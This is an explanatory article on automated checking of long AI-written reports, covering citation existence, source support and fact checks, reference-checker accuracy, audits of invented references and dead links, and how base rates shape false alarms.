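# Automated checking of long AI-written documents, analyses and research outside code

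## What has to be checked in a long AI-written document?

Automated checking uses software, called a checker, to find possible errors in a finished document. The checker may be a short script that redoes a sum or a large language model (LLM), the same kind of AI that writes many of the documents. AI systems now produce market reports, legal briefs, data analyses and research papers too long for most readers to check in full. Some of the longest are deep research reports, for which an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search) gathers many sources by itself and writes up the result with citations.

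In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a comparison of research agents on 144 tasks, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote about 5,300 words per report and Perplexity's agent about 9,000. Counts from shorter documents give a rough idea of how many claims, meaning statements that can be true or false, such reports contain. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos of 900 to 1,200 words each, and found an average of 48 to 63 claims per memo, depending on the agent. At that density, a 5,300-word report holds roughly 250 to 320 claims, though looser prose may hold fewer because investment memos are full of figures. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also put the number of checkable statements in a single deep research report in the hundreds, and warn that one hard claim can take hours to settle. This section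 considers what it would mean to check a report of about 300 claims, most of them with a link to a source.

### Six questions about one report

Checking a cited claim means checking separately whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. For example, a deep research report on HIV prevention stated that the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of its US participants preferred an injectable drug to daily pills. The report cited a press release from ViiV Healthcare, the drug's maker. The press release exists, but the specialist who examined the claim for Huang and colleagues found that it covers other groups of patients and mentions neither PILLAR nor the 75%. The specialist also marked the claim false, partly because the trial was due to run until December 2025. That date rules out final results in 2024 but not interim ones, and other trials had found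 similar preferences.

A program that only tested the link would have passed this sentence. That test is an existence check, which determines whether the source is real. A support check compares the source with the sentence that cites it, and a fact check tests the claim against all available evidence, cited or not.

Checking whether cited sources exist can be almost useless for judging whether they support the claims, even across a whole document. This was true of a report on customer service and AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 of its citations (GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it gains from finding errors). Five citations described a real source accurately, 28 had an altered title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero's staff then compared the sources they had found with KPMG's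 text. Twelve citations fully supported their claims, but only one of these was among the five accurate citations, and the other eleven had garbled details.

One of the five accurate citations was to an article about the bank UBS that does not describe the autonomous AI KPMG attributed to the bank. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London later told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's accounts of them were wrong. GPTZero lists the citations for all four organisations as failing to support the text. KPMG withdrew the document in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

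A cited source can also support a false claim. Another report that Huang and colleagues examined included the claim that some researchers train special models to grade long texts, and the paper it cited does contain that claim. But the paper had misdescribed earlier work, which used existing language models as judges. The claim would pass a check against its source but should fail a fact check. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, therefore requires separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. It also treats a failed download as missing evidence rather than a contradiction, which matters for any checker that uses the open web.

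If a sentence has no citation, a support check has no source to compare it with. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates hallucination, meaning invented content, from several kinds of missing or inadequate citation. The paper traces most errors in the final reports of AI-Q, an open-source research system, to the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

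Numbers need to be both recomputed and traced to their source. Recomputation, or calculating a reported figure again, would catch many of the wrong growth rates that made up between 6% and 25% of the errors in Luo and colleagues' memos, but it would miss a correct figure used in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by AI research agents and found 53 numbers that the agents' own files did not support as stated. Of these, 47 were real values from those files that belonged to a different experiment, run or metric. Catching such errors requires provenance, a record of which run or file each number came from.

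A report can also contradict itself. *TVIR* (2026), which grades reports that mix text and images, counts it as a contradiction when the results call success unlikely and the conclusion calls it almost certain. A checker can find this without outside sources, but it has to compare claims with one another, and 300 claims make 44,850 pairs.

Omissions are harder to check because there is no sentence to examine. A report may cite a favourable trial and leave out a larger meta-analysis (a study that pools many trials) with the opposite result, yet every claim in it could pass. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) requires a good report to be complete as well as well-grounded and consistent across its sources. Judgements are similarly hard to check. One report called reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, the "most promising"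 way to schedule construction projects under uncertainty. Huang and colleagues' specialist could only mark this claim inconclusive, because recent surveys of the field showed no such consensus.

Huang and colleagues derived 22 error types from mistakes they had seen in such reports, and ordered them by the stage of research where they arise. This section groups the main types by the check that should find them, which is more useful here, and adds a few from the other studies above.

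| Check | Errors it should find |
|---|---|
| Existence | Invented source; real source with altered title, author or date |
| Support | Finding credited to the wrong paper; similar but different term or metric; dropped condition; correlation presented as cause |
| Fact | Retracted or outdated source; mistake copied from a source; result stretched to another population; one small study treated as settled |
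| Numbers | Distorted count or percentage; wrong calculation; real value from the wrong run |
| Consistency | Two passages that conflict; a stated assumption that later reasoning violates |
| Completeness and judgement | Missing counter-evidence; one-sided choice of studies; conclusion stronger than the evidence |

### Why software is easier to check

A computer can test a program by running it. The programmer writes tests that specify the output the program must return for a given input, and the computer repeats them after every change, usually within minutes, without anybody rereading the code. Tests miss the cases that nobody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still do the wrong job. But a failed test is a definite signal, and it takes about as long to read whether the program has a thousand lines or a million.

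A paragraph has no equivalent of a software test. To check one sentence about the PILLAR trial, someone had to open a press release, consult a trial registry and know the neighbouring studies, and none of that work helps check the next sentence. *Nomad* (2026), which presents an agent that explores subjects and writes reports on them, acknowledges that there are no established best practices for evaluating long reports. Its check on numbers is typical of the substitutes in use. The program looks for a figure in the citations nearest the claim, then in the section's other citations, then in the rest of the report's citations, and finally in the text of earlier sections. A match shows that the figure occurs somewhere, but not that it measures the same thing there.

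Some parts of a document behave more like software. A computer can rerun the code behind a data analysis, and a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument, can check a mathematical proof once somebody has translated it into the right form. Other parts, such as headings, plans, open questions and opinions, contain nothing to verify. Luo and colleagues put 8% to 19% of the statements in their memos outside direct factual checking. Expert review can't replace a test. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral researchers to judge reports in their own specialties, which included planted claims with known answers. The researchers got 60.8% of the planted claims right.

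### How to count what a checker finds

Suppose 30 of the report's 300 claims are wrong. The base rate, the share of wrong items before any checking, is then 10%. A checker reaches a verdict on 240 claims, so its coverage is 80%. It can't judge the other 60, perhaps because their sources are behind a paywall. Of the 30 wrong claims, 24 are among the 240 it judged.

The checker now raises 36 flags, or warnings. Of these, 18 fall on wrong claims and 18 are false alarms on correct claims. The checker also passes six wrong claims as correct, and these are misses. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 18 out of 36, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors the checker flags among the claims it judged, here 18 out of 24, or 75%. Six more errors are among the claims it never judged, so it found 18 of the 30 errors in the whole report, and a reader who corrects every flagged error still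 has 12 left. A recall figure means little without a coverage figure, because developers can raise recall by letting a checker skip hard claims.

The base rate matters just as much. If the same checker is given a better report, with only 1% of claims wrong, it still flags three quarters of the errors it judges and one in twelve of the correct claims. It then raises about 20 false alarms for every 2 real errors, and precision drops from 50% to about 8%. Many readers would stop opening its warnings, even though the checker is no worse than before.

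Luo and colleagues found 1.2% to 1.8% of claims refuted, while Huang and colleagues found 27.0% unsupported. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. Luo and colleagues count a claim as refuted only if the company's own documents contradict it, which leaves out a further 5% to 11% that could not be settled from those documents. Huang and colleagues count unsettled claims as unsupported, and they chose to sample important and risky sentences. They also judge whole sentences, so a single unsupported detail is enough to fail one. Neither figure is the error rate of AI writing in general.

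Precision and recall can mislead because they depend on which class is counted as positive. Huang and colleagues compute both for the *supported* claims, so high precision in their tables means that few of the claims marked as supported are wrong. It does not measure how many of the warnings are correct.

### What it means for checking to scale

A long document is likely to contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. In Luo and colleagues' study, 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one claim that the company's documents contradicted, though fewer than 2 claims in 100 were wrong. If each of *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1.28%, the rate for the memos by Anthropic's Claude, this gives 47% for a 50-claim memo and 98% for a 300-claim report. The observed share for Claude's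 memos was lower, 41%, because errors cluster in some documents. Six such memos combined would still contain at least one error about 95% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and a reader could not tell which claims were wrong just by reading them.

A check scales if, for each document, the reader's time and the money spent running the checker both stay roughly level, or grow much more slowly than the work, while the number of errors that get through does not rise. A checker that is cheap to run can still take too much of the reader's time. At five minutes per flag, the 36 flags in the example take three hours to resolve, for a report that most people could read in under half an hour.

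A longer document mostly has more claims of the same kind to check. Greater autonomy, where an agent does more before a person looks at the work, may be harder to deal with than greater length. A human analyst usually remembers which run produced which number, but when an agent has done everything, nobody does, and the checker has to work it out from the files. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a short statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five fields, which the two researchers estimate would take them months to review fully. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those whom AI saves time spend over a quarter of that time checking its output.

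### A short history

Automated checks of published work began with narrow rules that did not require understanding the text. In the 2010s statcheck recalculated *p*-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, from the test results printed beside them, and GRIM tested whether a reported average was arithmetically possible for the stated number of participants. Researchers also trained models to compare single claims with evidence. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) traces that work up to systems that use language models to retrieve and weigh the evidence. From 2023 FActScore, followed by SAFE and VeriScore, split long AI answers into atomic claims, statements too small to divide usefully, and looked each one up. By 2026 the checkers had become agents. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval searches the literature and queries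 whole documents before it gives a verdict, and in some of their experiments a second agent audits the first one's verdicts. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result their research agents produced.

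## Can software tell whether a cited source exists?

Checking whether a cited source exists is more like a software test than most other checks on prose. A paper either exists or does not, and a program can look up every reference in public databases, which cover much of the academic literature. Current tools catch most invented references, but they also flag so many real ones that a reader may end up checking much of the list by hand.

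### How a reference checker works

A 2025 paper on computing education cited an article called "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", on pages 36 to 42 of a conference volume. No such article exists, and nothing in that volume starts on page 36. Denny, Barbre and colleagues found the reference while auditing their own field (*Testing Our Foundations*, 2027). A program could reach the same conclusion by extracting the reference from the document, parsing it into fields, looking up any identifier, matching the title and authors against databases, and searching the web if doubt remained, but each step can go wrong.

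Extracting references from a PDF is difficult because the file records where each character sits on the page, not where a reference starts or ends. A program can therefore merge two entries or leave a page number inside a title. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers at GESIS, a German social science institute, and counted inaccurate extraction among the main practical limits. A publisher's own data can also contain errors. Denny and colleagues worked from files supplied by the ACM, a computing society and publisher. Comparing author names left them with 828 suspect references to inspect. In 229 of these, the printed paper was right and the ACM's file was wrong, often because it had lost an "et al."

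Next the program splits the entry into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. The checker on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for scientists, uses the open language model gpt-oss-20b for this and falls back on fixed text patterns if the model fails. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's output varies, so the same reference can get different verdicts on different runs.

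If the reference has a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article, the program can look it up and compare the registered title and authors with the printed ones. This comparison is necessary because a fake reference can have a working DOI. When GPTZero, the company that audited the KPMG report, scanned papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, some of the fake references it found had real identifiers that led to unrelated papers. A real reference with a mistyped DOI can produce the same mismatch.

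Without an identifier, everything depends on matching the title and authors. AtomGPT's checker searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of over 200 million papers, for the closest candidates and gives each a score out of 100:

*S* = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The title and venue scores measure how similar the wording is, and the author score is the share of cited authors whose surnames appear on the real paper. A total of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated".

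These weights determine which references pass. The paper that cited "Novice Programming Mistakes" also cited a real title, "Conversing with Copilot", but with the wrong year and three people who did not write it. A perfect title match earns 60 points and a perfect venue match 15, so with no correct author the reference would score at most 75, or "partial". A reference with the same title and venue scores and one correct surname in five would reach 80 and pass. Leaving out a real author loses no points, which is sensible because most of the author errors that Denny and colleagues found were omissions. But if the parser fails to read the author field, the program uses the title score in its place, so a fake reference with a real title passes easily.

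Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on 100 fake references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Title scores averaged 62 across all 100 fakes and 94 across the 28 labelled partial. The checker caught most of these 28 through the author score, which averaged 8 for them and 60 for the six fakes labelled verified. A checker that compared only titles would have missed many more.

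The test included no real references, so it did not measure how often the program flags them by mistake. It could also count a malfunction as a success. When Semantic Scholar limits the number of requests and returns nothing, the score is zero and the program reports a likely hallucination, whether or not the reference is real.

Some real works are missing from the databases or go by several names. Of the 828 suspect references in the computing-education audit, 567 had nothing seriously wrong with them: 150 were committee and working-group reports, which people cite in many formats, 188 were acceptable variants of a correct reference, and 229 had been garbled in the ACM's files. Shortened titles can also prevent a match, so Denny and colleagues compared each cited title with the full title, the main title and the subtitle of every candidate. But loose matching can link a blog post to a paper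 with a similar name, and they had already discarded 450 false matches of this sort by hand.

Some checkers search the web for doubtful cases. RefChecker, one of the tools in the GESIS test, uses a language model to do this. A search can find works that no database lists, but it can also turn up evidence for papers that don't exist. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a reference to a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get a record once somebody cites it, and a careless checker would take that record as proof that the paper exists.

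### Five tools on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and found problems in 33. The problems included untraceable references, wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, and incorrect DOIs. They then ran five free tools on the same references.

| Tool | Problem references caught | Problem references missed | Sound references passed | Sound references flagged |
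|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, a recall of 97%, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so just under half of its warnings were right. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problem references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help separate the two on this test. This may be partly because HalRef expects either PDFs in the layout of the ACL conferences on language processing or a ready-made reference file.

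CheckIfExist flags about half of all sound references, and AtomGPT's checker may do the same. Neralla and colleagues call the two designs nearly identical, except that CheckIfExist consults several databases. If so, the fact that AtomGPT's checker catches 94 of 100 fakes is much less impressive.

This is a small test. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, and Badalova and Mayr picked documents they knew contained hallucinated citations. Even for a random sample of this size, RefChecker's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. The tools also accept different input formats, which may explain some of the differences between their results. Correcting for these problems would probably not bring a false-alarm rate near 50% down to the roughly 1% or lower that a checker needs for ordinary papers.

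### When few references are fake

Almost a third of the references in the GESIS test had something wrong with them. The share of invented references in ordinary papers is far smaller. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin et al., 2026) estimates it at 0.39% for the preprint server arXiv in 2025.

At that rate, 10,000 references contain about 39 fakes and 9,961 real ones. With its error rates from the GESIS test, RefChecker would flag about 38 of the fakes and about 5,050 of the real references, so roughly one flag in 134 would be right. At five minutes each, checking the flags would take more than 400 hours. Hallucinator, the best of the five tools on this measure, would still raise about 115 false alarms for every fake it caught. For half of RefChecker's flags to be right, it could flag only about one real reference in 260, instead of one in two.

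The comparison is rough because the 0.39% covers only references whose titles seem not to exist, while the GESIS test also counted wrong authors and DOIs. Including those errors would give the tools more real problems to find, but it would hardly change the number of sound references they flag, which is in the thousands.

The same tool works well on a document with many faulty citations. In the KPMG report, 40 of the 45 citations had altered details or were too vague to trace. At the same error rates, RefChecker would flag about 39 of those and two or three of the other five, so nearly every warning would be correct. These tools therefore suit documents that someone already has reason to distrust. If they are run on every document, readers will spend most of their effort checking false warnings.

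### How many invented references reach print

Audits of millions of papers must first deal with false alarms, and the two largest did so in different ways. Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*, May 2026) used strict filters. They examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive, and checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. According to Badalova and Mayr, Topaz's team treated a reference as suspicious only if the identifier's record did not match it and its title appeared in none of the major databases. The team then shortened the list with further filters, a language model and manual checks.

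The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that the rise went "vertical" in 2024. The audit doesn't show that AI wrote each fake reference, and some may come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated research.

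Yin and colleagues estimated how common hallucinated references are by measuring the share of cited titles that they could not find in databases. They used 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). Some titles were already untraceable before language models came into wide use, because of database gaps and ordinary mistakes, so they attributed only the increase over that earlier share to hallucination. If, say, 3.0% of titles were untraceable before and 3.4% are now, the estimate is 0.4%. The method can't identify which references are fake, but false alarms mostly cancel out so long as the databases are about as complete as before.

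The study estimates that papers posted in 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated references. The rate was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a summary of the study for biologists, dates the start of the rise in hallucinated references to mid-2024. Papers with linguistic signs of AI writing had more of them, as did papers by small or early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the hallucinated references.

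The two audits give very different figures for PubMed Central. One estimates that 0.27% of references are fake, or about one in 370, whereas Topaz and colleagues confirmed about one in 24,000. Some of the gap arises because their total goes back to the start of 2023, when fakes were much rarer, but most of it probably comes from the method. They checked only references with an identifier, which an invented reference may well lack, and dropped any case they could not confirm, so their figure is better read as a minimum. The 0.27% estimate would be too high if, for example, authors now cite more blog posts and reports that the databases don't cover.

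Smaller conference audits also found sharp increases in fake references. Sakai and colleagues counted 20 papers with hallucinated references at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and found 100 fake references in 53 of them, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. At the main computing-education symposium, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fake references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

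They kept the manual work manageable by checking only about 36% of the 113,588 references. They compared authors for the 39,620 that matched an ACM record and looked up another 904 that seemed to cite venues in their own field. This left 464 candidates to search for by hand, and a second reviewer searched for any that the first could not find. The check would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal, for example.

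Publishers have begun to punish authors for fake references. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on desk rejection (turning a paper down without further review). A *Nature* report that Badalova and Mayr cite has the headline "Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban". These penalties make false alarms much more harmful. A conference using a tool that flags half of all sound references could not fairly reject a paper until someone had checked each flagged reference by hand.

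### Dead and invented links

Deep research reports mostly cite web addresses, which are easier to check. The program requests the page and reads the server's status code. A 404 code means there is no page at that address now, but there may have been one before. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to classify dead links as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

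Researchers examined the links that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent did worst. It gave 113 links per report, of which about 21 were dead, including 15 that had probably never existed. OpenAI's research agent gave 41 links per report, of which four were dead, including one or two that were invented.

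The two research agents, from Google and OpenAI, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary models with web search. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links at higher rates, but this rests mostly on Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. All the dead links from four of OpenAI's other models were invented rather than stale, which suggests that those models composed some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results.

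The paper calls its figures for invented links lower bounds, which seems doubtful. The figures could be too high because the Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that it never archived counts as invented once it goes offline. They could also be too low, because the researchers left out all links where the server refused access, and a few of those may be dead.

The share of dead links also varies by subject. In a second test, three models answered questions from 32 fields and gave 168,021 links. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave dead links 4.0% of the time in mathematics and 17.4% of the time in healthcare.

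Rao and colleagues also built an 83-line checker called urlhealth, which labels each link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. When three models could call it while answering 435 questions, they replaced most of their bad links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

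These results leave out links whose status was unknown, which made up 10% to 20% of the total, mostly because of paywalls, slow servers and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked. If the other 11% are dead, about 3% of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were bad, rather than under 1%. That is still a large improvement, and the models made the corrections without any work from the reader. A working link may still lead to a page that says something other than what it is cited for.

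### Do the newest models still invent references?

All the models in the link study date from 2024 and 2025, and older models have done worse when citing from memory. Qian (2026) asked four of them, including GPT-4o, for references to support 144 claims, without web access. They produced 17,443 references, and an automated lookup found fewer than half of each model's. The share found fell furthest when the instructions restricted the years of publication, although the references were still perfectly formatted. The lookup used two databases, so it probably counted some real works as missing.

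On 28 November 2026, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly round-up on research integrity, included the line "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The best evidence for this comes from a study that retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) included a 2023 finding by Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited with GPT-3.5 were fake. Given the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the study's charts as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or close to zero.

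Queen and Zou class the finding as "expired", but the label is weaker than it sounds. It applies once the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect, here a fabrication rate of about 11%, even if individual models do much worse. Some models in their panel still invented references. The prompts also asked for short reviews, and a research agent that writes a long report from hundreds of pages has more chances to garble a source.

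The rise in published fake references is consistent with models getting better. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026, papers take months to appear, and many people use older or cheaper models. Fakes already in print can also spread when authors copy references from one another, as happened with Tay's ghost paper.

If better models cut the rate of fake references on arXiv to a tenth of the 2025 estimate, 10,000 references would contain about 4 fakes. A tool with RefChecker's error rates would still flag about 5,000 of the real ones.

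## Can software tell whether a source supports the claim?

Software can check whether a source supports a claim for about a cent per citation, but in recent tests its verdicts matched those of human annotators only about 70% of the time. Many of the disagreements concern sentences that slightly overstate their source, a common fault in reports by research agents.

### Checking one citation

In 1980 Porter and Jick published a short letter about hospital patients, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Other authors later cited it widely as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding before verifying* as a well-known case of miscitation. A research agent might write "Opioid painkillers rarely cause addiction" and link to the letter. The source is real and on topic,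 but the sentence omits that the patients were in hospital.

To catch this, a checker first has to decide which words the citation covers. That is easy here, but many citations come at the end of a paragraph or in the middle of a sentence. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that finds citations with text patterns, then uses a language model to match each one to its part of the sentence. The method of He and colleagues also rewrites the sentence so that it begins "The study" and contains only what the source could be expected to support. If the agent had added that doctors should therefore prescribe opioids more freely, the rewriting should remove that part, because it is the agent's own inference.

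The checker then needs the text of the source. Mocan and colleagues' tool obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science and physics but only 35% in biomedicine, the opioid letter's field.

Next, the checker looks for the relevant passages. It can rank passages by their similarity to the claim, or give a language model the whole text. The model in Mocan and colleagues' tool put the right passage among its top three 98% of the time on abstracts, but only 68% of the time on full papers. For the opioid sentence, the checker needs the words saying that the patients were in hospital. If it retrieves only the finding that few of them became addicted, it will judge the claim without that condition.

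Finally, a model labels the pair. Mocan and colleagues use four labels: supported, partially supported, not supported (the source contradicts the claim) and not enough information. The opioid sentence fits "partially supported". A model that relied on the letter's title would probably label it "supported". *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific surveys, instructs its judge not to infer support from titles.

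Mocan and colleagues tested the whole process on 145 citations from eight papers, and the tool's labels matched a single annotator's 71% of the time. When they differed, the tool was usually too strict. It marked 25 of the 118 citations that the annotator considered sound as only partially supported. At that rate, a report with 270 sound citations would produce about 57 false alarms, which would take nearly five hours to check at five minutes each. The test is a weak measure of how many bad citations the tool misses, because nearly all the citations in these papers were good.

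Better passages improve the verdicts considerably. He and colleagues tested 18 models with different versions of the claim and different sets of passages, and the choice of passages mattered much more than the wording of the claim. Searching with the rewritten claim found 64% of the relevant sentences, up from 50% with the original wording, and the models then did about as well as with passages chosen by people. The best fully automatic set-up scored 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across three labels. The best score with claims and passages prepared by people was 0.75, which means much of the difficulty is in judging whether the passages support the claim.

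The method costs about 1.2 cents per citation, mostly because a model has to read the whole cited paper. Checking 300 citations would cost less than $4.

### Why labels are hard to assign

Most support checks have a label for partial support, but they differ on whether it counts as a pass. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations whose identifiers were real. A judge model found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The pass rate is therefore 37% if partial support fails and 84% if it passes. *InsightRAG* counts partial support as a pass. When Mocan and colleagues did so on a set of biomedical citations, their tool agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, compared with 32% when they counted it as "not enough information".

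He and colleagues grade partial support as a minor error, which would probably include the opioid sentence. But the missing condition is the reason the letter became notorious. The label reflects how much of the claim the source supports, while a reader may care more about what the unsupported part would lead someone to do.

Methods also differ in how they treat paywalled sources. *CompareDR* does not count an unreadable source against the claim, but *InsightRAG* marks such citations as unsupported without consulting a model. Suppose a checker can't open 15% of a report's sources and finds support in 80% of the rest. The report scores 80% if the unreadable sources are left out and 68% if they count as failures. Partly paywalled articles are a worse problem, since the checker may not detect that text is missing. Some of the reviewers who tried Mocan and colleagues' tool found that it had read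 only the free first pages of an article and then labelled the claim "not supported".

A claim can also need two sources. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, gives the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", with the launch date in one source and the funding in the other. A checker that judges each link separately will mark both citations as faulty, even though together they fully support the claim. *CompareDR* allows its verifier to combine sources but not to fill in a missing premise. The verifier also has to consider whether a link in a paragraph belongs to the sentence being checked.

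These rules help, but the model does not always follow them. A report by Google's Gemini on removing alcohol from wine claimed that a spinning cone column, running in two stages at 26–32°C and 35–45°C, recovers all of the aroma. The study it cited was about GoLo, a process with no moving parts and different operating conditions. *CompareDR*'s verifier caught the mismatch, and the report's score on one test of its evidence fell from 4 to 3 out of 5, but the verifier's own summary of the study was incomplete on aroma recovery. A wider audit also found cases where the verifier, against its instructions, had lowered a score because a source was inaccessible.

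### Relevant pages, unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable research agents' citations are. The team, at the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models web search and research questions from a pool of 130. A parser, a program that reads the report's formatting, extracted the links and matched them to sentences without using a language model. It assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

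Each pair of sentence and source received three scores. One records whether the link opened, and another whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence. The third, called "Fact Check" in the paper, measures support in the sense used here. A sentence passes if the page backs its facts, and fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the matter uncertain. Seven of the 14 models scored as follows.

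| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of the claim-source pairs passed the support check. A reader who only checked that a few links looked right would learn very little about whether the sentences are accurate.

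The support scores may be too low, though. The parser can assign a citation to sentences the writer never meant it to cover. The judge also checks one source at a time, so it may mark a claim that needs two sources as unsupported by each. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often it was right.

The researchers also varied how many times an agent could use its tools. With at most two calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's pairs passed the support check. This fell to 45.9% with 10 calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have more material to combine. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to sentences that draw on several pages, which this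 method handles badly. Either way, a support check would flag far more pairs from agents that search for longer.

### Comparing every statement with every source

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR) compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists, whether or not the statement cites that source. It builds two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the support grid marks which sources a language model judged to support it.

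Most of their eight measures come from these grids. The paper illustrates them with an answer that has seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | A debate question gets only pro or only con statements | No |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and very confident in tone | No |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | 6 of 7 |
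| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
| Source necessity | Share of sources needed to cover all the supported statements | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all the supporting links that the answer cites | 4 of 10 |

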